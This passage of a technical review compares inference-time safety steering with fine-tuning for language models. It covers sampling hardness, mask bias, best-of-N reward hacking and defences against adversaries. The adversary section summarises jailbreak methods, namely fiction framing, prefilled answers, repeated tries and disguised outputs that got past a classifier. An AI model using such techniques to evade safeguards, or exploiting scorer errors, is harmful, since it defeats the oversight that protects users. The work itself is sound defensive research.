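Sampling can be hard even when the score curves downwards and depends on a single direction. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 does, since 5 + 8 = 3 + 4 + 6. Suppose the base model puts each number in one of two groups by assigning it +1 or −1 at random, and let D be the difference between the groups' sums. If the list has d numbers, the score is −(d + 5)·D². Equal splits score zero, and all others score so low that the tilted distribution produces an equal split at least 99.5% of the time if one exists. An efficient sampler could therefore be used to solve the partition problem efficiently.

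That would imply that NP is contained in BPP, so every problem whose solutions are easy to check would have a fast randomised program. Few researchers expect this. The proof, however, needs scores with exponentially large coefficients, and it doesn't rule out a method whose running time grows with the size of those coefficients, though Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists. It also concerns the worst case, so a particular robot model with a particular penalty may be easy, as the bell curve was. But a neural safety classifier generally doesn't meet the conditions under which the efficient methods are guaranteed to work.

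### Measuring closeness by distance moved

The answer changes if KL divergence isn't the measure of closeness. Transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, measures how far outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The best steered distribution then comes from drawing an ordinary output x and moving it to the point y that maximises

r(y) − λ · ‖y − x‖²,

where λ now sets the price of moving. For scores that curve downwards, this is a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The hard case above therefore becomes easy, while some scores that curve upwards become hard.

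In one of Moitra and colleagues' examples, the base model has two equally likely groups of outputs, centred on −2 and 2, and the score favours outputs near 2. Tilting leaves both groups roughly where they were but cuts the left group's share from 50% to about 11%. Transport keeps both shares at 50% but moves the left group's centre from −2 to 0, where the base model rarely produces outputs.

Projection is a transport method of this kind. If unsafe outputs score minus infinity and safe ones score zero, the best move for an unsafe output is to the nearest safe point. Projection therefore keeps each output close to where it started, while rejection sampling keeps the relative probabilities of the safe outputs. This is why Bhattacharya and colleagues had to make plausibility a separate aim in CS-Pi. Distance in space is often a reasonable measure of how much a robot arm's movement has changed,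 but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a harmful text answer and the nearest safe one.

### How token masks distort whole answers

Enforcing hard limits on text can also introduce bias. A program can enforce a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a database query, by masking. At each step, it gives zero probability to every token that would make a valid ending impossible, then rescales the remaining probabilities. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the finished text always obeys the grammar, but that its distribution generally differs from the base model's distribution restricted to valid texts.

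Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the example of a grammar that accepts 17 strings, which are the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1, plus 00000. If the base model chooses every digit by a fair coin toss, each valid string should have probability 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because either first digit can lead to a valid string, so the mask allows both equally, and after a 0 it allows only zeros.

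The effect also appears in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When Park and colleagues asked it for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time without the mask for this grammar, but only 30% of the time with it, because the mask forced many answers to be 00000.

An exact sampler would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the base model's continuation after it will be valid. That chance is the value function with validity in place of safety. A mask replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero. Einbinder and colleagues' value filter has a similar bias, because any token whose forecast passes the threshold keeps its full weight, whether 50% or 90% of its continuations are safe.

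Park and colleagues' fix, ASAp, updates its estimates after each sample. After drawing 00000, the program records how much probability the mask removed along the way and uses this to lower its estimate for the first digit 0. With enough samples, the estimates converge on the exact values. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the program can correct for an invalid continuation only after it has encountered it. When there are many invalid continuations, ASAp becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

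Another repair is to train a small predictor in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 unconstrained answers for each grammar and trained a model to predict, from the current position in the grammar and the next token, whether the finished text would be valid. Their program multiplies the masked probabilities by this prediction, much as FUDGE does for other attributes.

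They tested the learned correction with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 small grammars. The KL divergence from the correct distribution averaged about 0.16 for plain masking and 0.035 for the corrected version. Masking's error ranged from 0.006 to 0.52, so the distortion is sometimes negligible. ASAp averaged 0.35 after 100 samples, worse than plain masking, which shows how slowly it can converge. The learned correction was less reliable on four database queries, and plain masking came closest to the correct distribution on one of them. These forecasts had a parser that tracks exactly where the text stands in the grammar, but no such parser exists for harm.

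### Sequential Monte Carlo

Instead of correcting each token's probability in advance, a program can let errors happen and compensate for them afterwards. Sequential Monte Carlo does this with a group of unfinished answers, called particles. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps until every answer is complete:

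1. The program extends each particle by one token, using the mask.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place, and by any change in the score from slower checks, such as running the unfinished code.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, it draws a new group from the old one in proportion to the weights. Promising particles get copied and poor ones disappear.

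The binary strings show why the weights work. Half the particles start with 0. At each of the next four digits, the mask removes half the probability, so the weight of these particles falls to (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The particles that start with 1 keep a weight of 1. The string 00000 therefore gets a share of (1/16)/(1 + 1/16), or 1/17, which is the correct probability.

Loula and colleagues used ten particles on four tasks. The table shows three of the tasks; the fourth, writing Python code, had no grammar mask. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

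| Method | Stating a planning goal | Designing molecules | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| Mask only | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Full method, with slower checks and resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 |

Correcting the mask's bias helped on two of the three tasks, but most of the overall improvement came from the slower checks. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may distort these tasks less than it distorts ordinary prose. They also estimated each method's distance from the target distribution on one typical problem per task, and the weighted methods were closer in every case.

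Sequential Monte Carlo has trouble when safe outputs are rare. The number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the distribution that generates the particles. If the base model generates them and a share s of its answers is safe, that divergence is log(1/s), so the number needed grows like 1/s. Rejection sampling also takes 1/s draws on average, so sequential Monte Carlo has no advantage unless some signal distinguishes good particles from bad ones early. Without such a signal, if 1% of answers are safe, there is about a 90% chance that none of ten particles would end safely.

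An early signal requires a score for unfinished text, which *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls a prefix potential. The ideal score is the value function, which Loula and colleagues describe as typically intractable. If the score doesn't change until the last sentence, resampling happens too late to help. Safety may be a relatively easy case, because the first few words often determine whether a fine-tuned model refuses.

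Resampling also reduces variety because it copies the best particles. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) notes this problem and recommends resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If one particle has a weight of 1 and nine others have 0.01 each, it is about 1.2. After resampling, nearly all ten answers would share the same opening. They may still differ later, but a user who asked for ten ideas would probably get variations on a single idea.

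### Whether fine-tuning does better

Fine-tuning aims at the same tilted distribution and avoids some of these problems. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, so it can teach a model that a harmless-looking first token usually leads to a bad ending. *GrammarRL* (2026) generates text through a grammar mask, rewards the finished result and penalises divergence from the frozen model, so the model could learn to avoid openings that lead to bad endings. But the training may change the relative proportions of valid answers unless the penalty is strong and the training runs to its optimum.

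Training often stops well short of the tilted distribution. Karan and colleagues say that one family of methods, which trains diffusion models by treating steering as a control problem, needs too much compute to run long enough to approach it. The hardness result also applies to fine-tuning, because an efficient training run followed by ordinary sampling would itself be an efficient sampler. A long enough training run could in principle do the hard computation once, so that each later sample takes little compute.

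Stopping early matters because the objective penalizes lost variety only lightly. By the formula in the first section, a model falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the tilt. Suppose the ideal model has many equally likely safe answers and the trained one no longer produces half of them. The divergence is log 2, so with β at 0.1 the shortfall is only 0.07, on a scale where the penalty for a harmful answer is 1. If the trained model loses 99% of the answers, the shortfall is 0.46.

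Even a perfect result preserves less of the base model's distribution than it seems to, because a reward model rarely gives two safe answers exactly the same score. If it scores one style 0.23 higher than another and β is 0.1, the ratio of the first style to the second becomes ten times what it was in the base model. Exact steering with the same reward model would cause the same shift.

This can also worsen calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and is right about such answers 70% of the time. If a reward model scores that answer 0.2 higher than the alternative, tilting with β at 0.1 raises its probability to about 95%, though the answer is no more likely to be true. A scorer that measures only safety and gives all safe answers the same score would avoid this problem under either approach.

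Harmless prompts can be used to test whether a method keeps the base model's distribution. If every likely answer to a prompt is safe, exact tilting with a pure safety score should change nothing. SafeDPO's extra refusals of harmless prompts therefore change the model's behaviour in a way that wasn't needed for safety. Steering can cause comparable damage. For example, guidance with CLIP made Stable Diffusion 3's images for harmless captions much less like real photographs.

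Best-of-N has the best evidence for text, because it and BOND, its distilled version, compared well with reinforcement learning on reward and divergence in the experiments described earlier. But you can't tell from a single divergence figure which outputs a model has lost. Removing every harmful answer from a model that is harmful half the time gives a divergence of log 2, and so does removing half the answers of a model that is always safe.

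Özgü and colleagues' way of measuring distortion avoids this problem. They draw answers from the base model, discard the invalid ones and compare how the two models divide probability among the rest. The same procedure would measure how much a safety method disturbs acceptable answers if a safety test replaced the grammar. A fine-tuned language model is easy to check because one pass through the network gives the probability of any text. For best-of-N or guided diffusion, a developer would usually have to estimate those probabilities from many samples.

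## How reliable each approach is in direct comparison

Most experiments so far have compared a new method with methods that used different data or models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to a like-for-like test. It compares steering and fine-tuning using the same starting models, the same preference data and, where a method needed one, the same limit on harm.

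### Turning a limit on harm into a score

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) takes Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost of a model's answers, here called τ, and applies it with the weights frozen. For any fixed price of harm λ, the best model is the base model tilted by the score r − λc, where r is the helpfulness reward and c the cost. That leaves one unknown number, which LARA finds by minimising

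g(λ) = β · E[log E[exp((r − λc)/β)]] + λτ.

The inner average is over the base model's answers to a prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost of the tilted model's answers. Raising λ never increases that average cost, so a program can find the right λ by bisection.

Suppose half the base model's answers have a cost of 1, half have a cost of −1, all are equally helpful, and β is 1. The tilted model's average cost is then −tanh(λ), so meeting a limit of −0.5 requires a λ of about 0.55. No λ can bring the average below −1, because none of the base model's answers has a lower cost.

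Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled answers each. To be cautious, they recalculated it on 10,000 resampled versions of this set and used a value near the top of the resulting range. The table shows their results at different limits when they used the score to pick the best of 20 drafts from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost reached |
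|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | – |

The method met every limit the base model could meet. The jump in λ near −4.5 and the failure at −5 come from the base model's limited coverage. The limits don't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers, because the researchers trained the cost model on rankings, which determine only the differences between costs. They chose limits of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen to suit each model's starting level.

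The guarantee behind λ applies to methods that choose among complete answers, because the cost limit and the tilt refer to complete answers. Token-level methods can only approximate that tilt, so Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated λ a heuristic when such methods use it.

Even for complete answers, the evidence for the calibration is mostly experimental. The paper proves that the estimated λ approaches the correct value as the number of prompts and answers grows, but the error bound contains large exponential factors. With 20 answers per prompt, the bound allows an error in average cost of more than seven times the largest possible cost, even if |r − λc| never exceeds β, so it places no useful limit on the error.

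### The comparison with Safe RLHF and SafeDPO

Chittepu and colleagues ran the experiments on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They first trained both models to follow instructions using supervised examples, and every method started from these versions. They trained the scorers and the fine-tuned models on BeaverTails, a public collection of answers that people had compared separately for helpfulness and harm. The main test, on Llama, used 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, and the Qwen test used 256.

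A public 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the Llama answers for helpfulness, and a public cost model of the same size scored them for harm. GPT-4o-mini also rated each answer from 1 to 10 on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Judged by reward and cost models | Judged by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (fine-tuning) | Best balance of all methods | Best balance of all methods |
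| SafeDPO (fine-tuning) | Less helpful than calibrated best-of-20, similar harmlessness | About level with best-of-20 |
| Best-of-20, calibrated λ | Best balance among steering methods | About the same at every λ tested |
| Token-level steering | More harmless but less helpful than the starting model | Controlled Decoding did best; ARGS was still unhelpful |

Fine-tuning therefore did better only when it used Safe RLHF's full reinforcement-learning procedure. Best-of-20 did about as well as SafeDPO without changing the model's weights. Among the token-level methods, Controlled Decoding was the most harmless, and its harmlessness improved steadily as λ rose. Chittepu and colleagues attribute its lead to its scorer, which, unlike those of ARGS and of Rashid and colleagues, was trained to predict the final score from unfinished text.

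The token-level methods may have performed worse than they could have, because all of them used a single steering weight of 2 and ARGS is known to deteriorate when that weight is too high. The researchers also wrote their own versions of SafeDPO and Controlled Decoding because neither had public code.

### What the judges measured

With the reward and cost models as judges, raising λ from 0 to 0.6 made the best-of-20 answers much less harmful, and raising it further to 2.0 mostly made them less helpful. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly differed between the three settings. To find out why, Chittepu and colleagues measured the correlation between each judge's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all the methods and settings. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini's two ratings both reflect a single impression of overall quality,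 and they recommend relying on the specialised models.

That explanation is plausible, but a high correlation can also be correct, because a garbled or evasive answer is bad on most measures and some methods may be better at both tasks. The specialised judges come from the research group that produced BeaverTails and probably share some of its labellers' habits, so a steering method that exploits those habits would score higher with these judges than with independent ones. Safe RLHF came first and best-of-20 was close to SafeDPO under both kinds of judge, so these findings are the most reliable.

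Small models are useful for this kind of test because one team can train every method on identical data, but they can't show whether the ranking holds for a model a hundred times larger. A larger base model gives steering more good drafts to choose from, but it may also learn more from fine-tuning, and nobody knows which effect would be bigger. The paper repeats its calibration test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and finds the same pattern, but it doesn't repeat the comparison with fine-tuning on that model.

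### Other head-to-head tests

Some results favour steering, including those in *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small "doctor" model to steer a large frozen "patient". The method first prompts the patient to behave well and then badly, and measures how much each token's log-probability differs between the two. Tokens with a large difference are rewarded if they appear in an answer that people preferred and penalised if they appear in a rejected one, while neutral words such as "and" get neither. The doctor is trained on these token scores and then adjusts the patient's token choices as the patient generates text.

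Shen and colleagues report that this method outperformed fine-tuning with DPO. They also argue that a common alternative, spreading one score for a whole answer across its tokens, makes the large model imitate the small reward model and so limits the large model to the small one's ability. The DPO result is consistent with the LARA comparison because ordinary DPO has no separate safety objective and is a weaker baseline than Safe RLHF.

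*EnchTable* (2025), by contrast, found that two generation-time methods made the answers of models specialised for writing code moderately safer but noticeably less useful. One method restricted the choice of tokens and the other only added a fixed safety reminder to the prompt, so the test didn't include a strong steering method. The paper attributes a lack of fine control to the frozen weights, which seems too general a conclusion to draw from two simple methods.

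Newer experiments on images suggest that whether the developer changes the weights may matter less than what the developer optimises. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026) used reinforcement learning to train only a set of vectors added to the internal activations of a frozen image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The vectors improved the model's rendering of written words and its scores for human preference more than fine-tuning the weights did. People preferred the steered images to the base model's 60% to 65% of the time, and rated them equal to the fine-tuned models' images. This is steering in the second sense of the word, and it still requires a training run.

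Steering vectors not trained for the task can do far less. In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026), adding fixed vectors to Qwen3-1.7B-Base raised its average accuracy in mathematics from 18.74% to 18.86%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 25.47% without steering, and to 30.34% with steering used during training to explore more varied solutions.

The two approaches can also complement each other. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) started with two image models that reinforcement learning had already improved, then steered them with the critic, a network that had learned to predict rewards during that training. Gradient guidance from the critic beat best-of-n on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but lost to it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Guidance followed by best-of-n had the highest reward on both models. None of these image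 and mathematics tests measured safety, so they are evidence of the methods' general strength but only indirect evidence of how often harmful output gets through.

### Why more drafts can make answers worse

Errors in the scorer limit how reliable any of these methods can be. This is clearest in best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N drafts. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful but the scorer mistakenly rates it above all others. The user then gets a harmful answer whenever one appears among the drafts, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. That is 0.4% for four drafts, 9.5% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand.

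Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general theory. They measure the scorer's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true quality of the base model's answers. They then ask how far the chosen answer falls short of one from a better model q*. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most

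C/N + √(N·ε²).

Here C measures coverage, the average of q*(x)/p(x) over the better model's answers, where p is the base model. If the better model gives only the base model's good answers, and these make up a share s of the base model's answers, then C is 1/s. The first term falls with more drafts because the program is more likely to find a good answer. The second rises because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely as in the base model, including rare ones that the scorer gets badly wrong.

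Coverage also limits every other method whose only information about quality comes from the scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no such method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ · √(C·ε²). In the example above, ε² is about 0.001 if the deceptive answer has a true quality of 0 and a score of 1, and the scorer makes no other mistakes. The limit is then about 0.08 if 1% of the base model's answers are good (C = 100), but 0.79 if only one in ten thousand is (C = 10,000), which is so high that the scorer is of little use.

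Best-of-N doesn't always reach that limit, even with the best possible N. Its shortfall can be as large as (C·ε²)^(1/3), again ignoring constants and logarithms. When C·ε² is 0.001, the cube root is 0.1, while the square root is about 0.03.

### A pessimistic sampler

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose gives each answer a weight of

max{(score − λ)/β, 0},

where λ is a cut-off (unrelated to the price of harm in LARA) and β sets the caution. The program works in two steps:

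1. It draws N answers and sets λ so that their average weight is 1.
2. It goes through a set of drafts and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts.

An answer's weight increases linearly with its score, so even the most overrated answer gains only a limited amount of weight. With more drafts, the program's choices match these weights more closely, but the limit doesn't rise.

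If every ordinary answer in the example scores 0.5, the deceptive one scores 1 and β is 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.40 and the deceptive answer's weight is about 6. The user then gets the deceptive answer 0.6% of the time, however many drafts the program draws. The tilted distribution with the same β multiplies the deceptive answer's odds by e⁵, or 148, and returns it 13% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because β weighs a different penalty in each method. Huang and colleagues point to an earlier proof that the tilted distribution can miss the best guarantee at every β. The tilted distribution, which is the target of both RLHF and many steering methods, is therefore ideal only when the scorer makes no errors.

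Most tests of the sampler used mathematics problems, where a computer can check the final answer. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percent, relative to the small model Phi-3-Mini without steering.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192, school maths | Pessimistic, school maths | Best-of-8,192, advanced maths | Pessimistic, advanced maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
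| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice between best-of-N and the pessimistic sampler. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made the generative model worse at school mathematics than it was without steering, and the pessimistic sampler prevented this. Most of the other differences between the two samplers are within the margin of error, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tuned β for the pessimistic sampler but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

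They suspect that best-of-N did well because every answer was either right or wrong. In their theory, best-of-N is nearly optimal in this case once N is tuned. A label that marks each answer as safe or harmful is also binary, so best-of-N with a modest number of drafts may work well for safety too.

### A dispute over the right measure

Sriraman and Block (2026), one of whom had worked on the pessimistic sampler, take a more favourable view of best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They compare methods by win rate, which is how often a steered answer beats an ordinary one from the base model, instead of by average quality. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a reward may mean very little. By win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic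 sampler can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative.

Drawing too many drafts still causes reward hacking under this measure. Sriraman and Block suggest drawing N drafts and returning a random one from the top N/M, which makes any answer at most about M times as likely as before. With M at 10, the deceptive answer from the example would reach the user about 1% of the time, whether the program drew a hundred drafts or a million.

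The win rate has a serious drawback for safety because it measures how often one answer is worse than another, but not how much worse. An answer that loses narrowly and one that helps somebody make a weapon both count as one loss. Where rare harms dominate the risk, average quality with a large enough penalty for disasters seems the better measure.

### Finding the number of drafts at which to stop

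*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. Its method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both the scorer's marks and trusted marks to calculate the number of drafts, N, at which true quality stops improving. HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks a draft at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score).

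One simulation made the scorer wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 drafts up, a tuned soft version of best-of-N had roughly 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Another experiment used very small reward models trained on preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong. In runs where these scorers led to reward hacking, tuning found the steering strength at which true reward peaked. Where a scorer was always at odds with true quality, the best choice was no steering.

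HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. The theorem is stated for any true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the only good answers lie between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the scorer's ranking or above the 99.9999th. Best-of-N then returns a good answer about 10% of the time with one draft, 95% with 50, 1% with 5,000 and 99% with five million. Such a scorer would be odd, and experiments usually show a single peak, but a developer can't assume there will be only one.

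Getting the trusted marks is a bigger practical obstacle. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every answer, but a sample of ordinary answers may contain no examples of a rare, serious harm. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) similarly criticizes the theory as a whole for generally assuming a scorer of known accuracy and leaving out how developers would learn one from a limited number of comparisons.

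### Reward hacking in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model against a scorer exposes it to the same errors as steering with that scorer. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* cites evidence that fine-tuning an image model too hard raises its reward while making its images worse and less varied. *MIRA* (2025) describes reward hacking in an image-steering method that searches for the starting noise with the highest reward. For language models, Khalaf and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF can lead to reward hacking despite its divergence penalty if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors.

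The risk depends on how much a method can raise the probability of an answer that the scorer overrates. Best-of-16 can multiply that probability by at most 16. The RLHF optimum can multiply it by as much as e^(1/β) when rewards run from 0 to 1, which is about 22,000 at a β of 0.1. Training usually stops before reaching that optimum, but the lower limit still makes best-of-N with few drafts more reliable when the scorer is poor.

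Fine-tuning has the practical advantage that developers can check the finished model for unwanted behavior and go back to an earlier version if they find any. A steering program runs a new search for every prompt, so the scorer's worst errors may first appear when the system is in use. Either approach can use the pessimistic remedy, since Huang and colleagues adapted their version from a training method with the same kind of penalty.

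### Reshaping the reward

Staying close to the base model out of caution about the scorer also preserves the base model's faults. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) gives an example in which a base model answers a political question with a slanted reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Tilting the model's probabilities by those values with β at 1 raises the neutral share only to 23%. If the scorer assigns 0 and 3 instead, the share rises to 69%. With two possible answers, this has the same effect as tripling the steering strength, so changing the scores differs from stronger steering only when there are more than two.

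In the general case, Wang and colleagues treat the choice of reward as a game in which the designer moves first and the steered model responds. They allow rewards only between 0 and a bound B, which limits how far the model can move from the base model. The designer does best by giving B to every answer whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The best threshold equals the resulting model's average true reward. A program can estimate it for each prompt from ten sampled answers, again by repeated halving. In practice, a smooth curve replaces the sharp step so that small differences near the threshold don't flip the reward.

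They added this shaping to ARGS and Controlled Decoding on two 8-billion-parameter models and two public datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. The table gives the average reward.

| Model and dataset | Unsteered | ARGS | ARGS, shaped | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
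| Llama 3, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | – | – |
| Llama 3, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | – | – |

Shaping improved scores in all six comparisons, though usually by much less than steering itself had. The same reward model steered the text and scored it, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge answers to 300 prompts. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as good as or better than the unshaped ones 66.8% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds because the figure counts ties as successes. If a third of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score about 67%.

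In the table, Controlled Decoding didn't improve Llama at all, even before shaping, although it was the strongest token-level method in the LARA comparison. ARGS raised the reward of both models in the table but made answers less helpful in the LARA comparison. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each model and dataset, stopping before the answers got worse. Token-level steering seems to need that tuning each time the model or task changes.

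## How each approach holds up against adversaries

A scorer's mistakes do more damage when an attacker is searching for them. The attacker's success depends on what they control, so it helps to classify attackers by their access.

### Three levels of access

Most attackers can only write prompts, like anyone with an account on a chat service. The company runs the model, so they can't switch off the scorer used for steering or undo fine-tuning by changing the weights. They have to find wording that gets past these defenses, and repeated attempts improve their odds. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a hundred tries is about 63%.

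Some interfaces let users set sampling options, such as temperature, or write the opening words of the answer. This especially weakens fine-tuning, because training sets the probabilities for ordinary sampling, and trained refusals often depend on the first few words. A steering program still scores whatever comes next, as long as the company running the model controls the sampling. The company can also withhold these options.

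An attacker who has the weights, through an open release or theft, controls the whole system and can turn off the scorer or train the model further.

### Can a prompt mislead the scorer?

Many jailbreaks change how the model interprets a request, for example by presenting it as fiction. The main argument for a separate scorer is that this framing doesn't affect how it scores a given answer, as long as the answer is its only input. In the formula for the tilted distribution, the prompt changes the base probabilities p(x) but not the score r(x).

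Even when a prompt can't mislead the scorer, its effect on the model can outweigh the scorer's. In the three-answer example, a clever prompt raised the harmful share from 1.5% to 55%, even with tilting applied. To undo that, the operator would have to lower β from 0.5 to about 0.16. A hard constraint avoids this problem, provided the scorer recognises the harm.

A scorer that reads only the model's answers may not hold up against adversaries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past such a classifier by having the model disguise its answers. These attacks also made the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. A scorer that also reads the prompt can often recognize disguised answers, but it then has to process text that the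 attacker wrote.

The objection is stronger when the scorer reads the internal states of the model it protects. If a prompt changes how the model represents a request, it may mislead both the model and the scorer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues instead that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the final answer. The tests described below partly support this.

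### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, a paper from April 2026, steer a model through its input. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their program shifts these numbers by too little to turn any token into a different one:

1. It generates an answer and has OpenAI's moderation service score it from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. The highest score counts.
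2. If that score is 0.1 or more, the program makes several copies of the embeddings, adds different random noise to each, and generates and scores an answer from each copy.
3. It averages the noise, weighting each copy by how much its score changed. This estimates the direction that raises the score, and the program moves the embeddings the other way.
4. It repeats the process up to ten times, until the score is below 0.1.

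The table shows how many answers the moderation service flagged as harmful. The 2,000 jailbreak prompts came from a public collection called WildJailbreak, and the 400 direct requests came from HarmBench.

| Model | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after | Direct requests, before | Direct requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
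| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the same service guided the search and judged the result. The program stops when the service gives a low score, so a flagged answer is likely only if the search fails. The results show that the search usually succeeds, but the table would not include harm that the service missed. Three rival defences left between 85 and 199 flagged answers on the Llama jailbreaks, but none of them optimised against the service's scores.

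Saglam and Kalogerias also ran the method on 210 harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, and the harm scores didn't rise. This is weak evidence that the method preserves helpfulness, because an unnecessary refusal would also get a low score. The answers to most of these prompts probably didn't change, because the program changes nothing when the first score is below 0.1.

The test prompts came from fixed collections that predate the method, so the figures don't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The experiments also covered only the first 128 tokens of each answer. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that the method amplifies a model's existing safety training and can't fully replace it, a limit that Gemma's results point to.

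### A gate between two models

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, February 2026) uses a small safety-trained model to correct a larger one. The "single neuron" is a simple running total, added outside both models, that determines when the small model may intervene.

Before the answer begins, the large model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 on four aspects of risk, such as severity. A formula combines the ratings, and the result sets the strength α at 0.9 for risky prompts and 0.1 for others. At each token, the program then measures the disagreement I between the two models' next-token probabilities, from 0 for none to 1 for total disagreement. It updates the running total v by the rule

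v ← (1 − 1/τ) · v + I,

where τ sets how slowly old disagreements fade. When v reaches a threshold, the program changes the large model's probabilities to

P(large) + α · [P(small) − P(large)],

picks the most likely token and resets v. Otherwise it uses the large model alone. Suppose τ is 2 and the threshold is 0.75. A single disagreement of 0.8 triggers the gate at once. A steady disagreement of 0.4 takes the total through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and triggers the gate at the fourth token.

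The next table shows results before and after Shen and colleagues added the gate. The first two columns give the share of attacks that produced harmful answers, as judged by another language model. The ranges cover three automated jailbreak methods and attacks in which the attacker supplied the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Model | Automated jailbreaks | Answers already begun | Correct on school mathematics | Errors on XSTest |
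|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76–96% → 2–6% | 67% → 4–8% | 21.5% → 17.8% | 14.0% → 18.2% |
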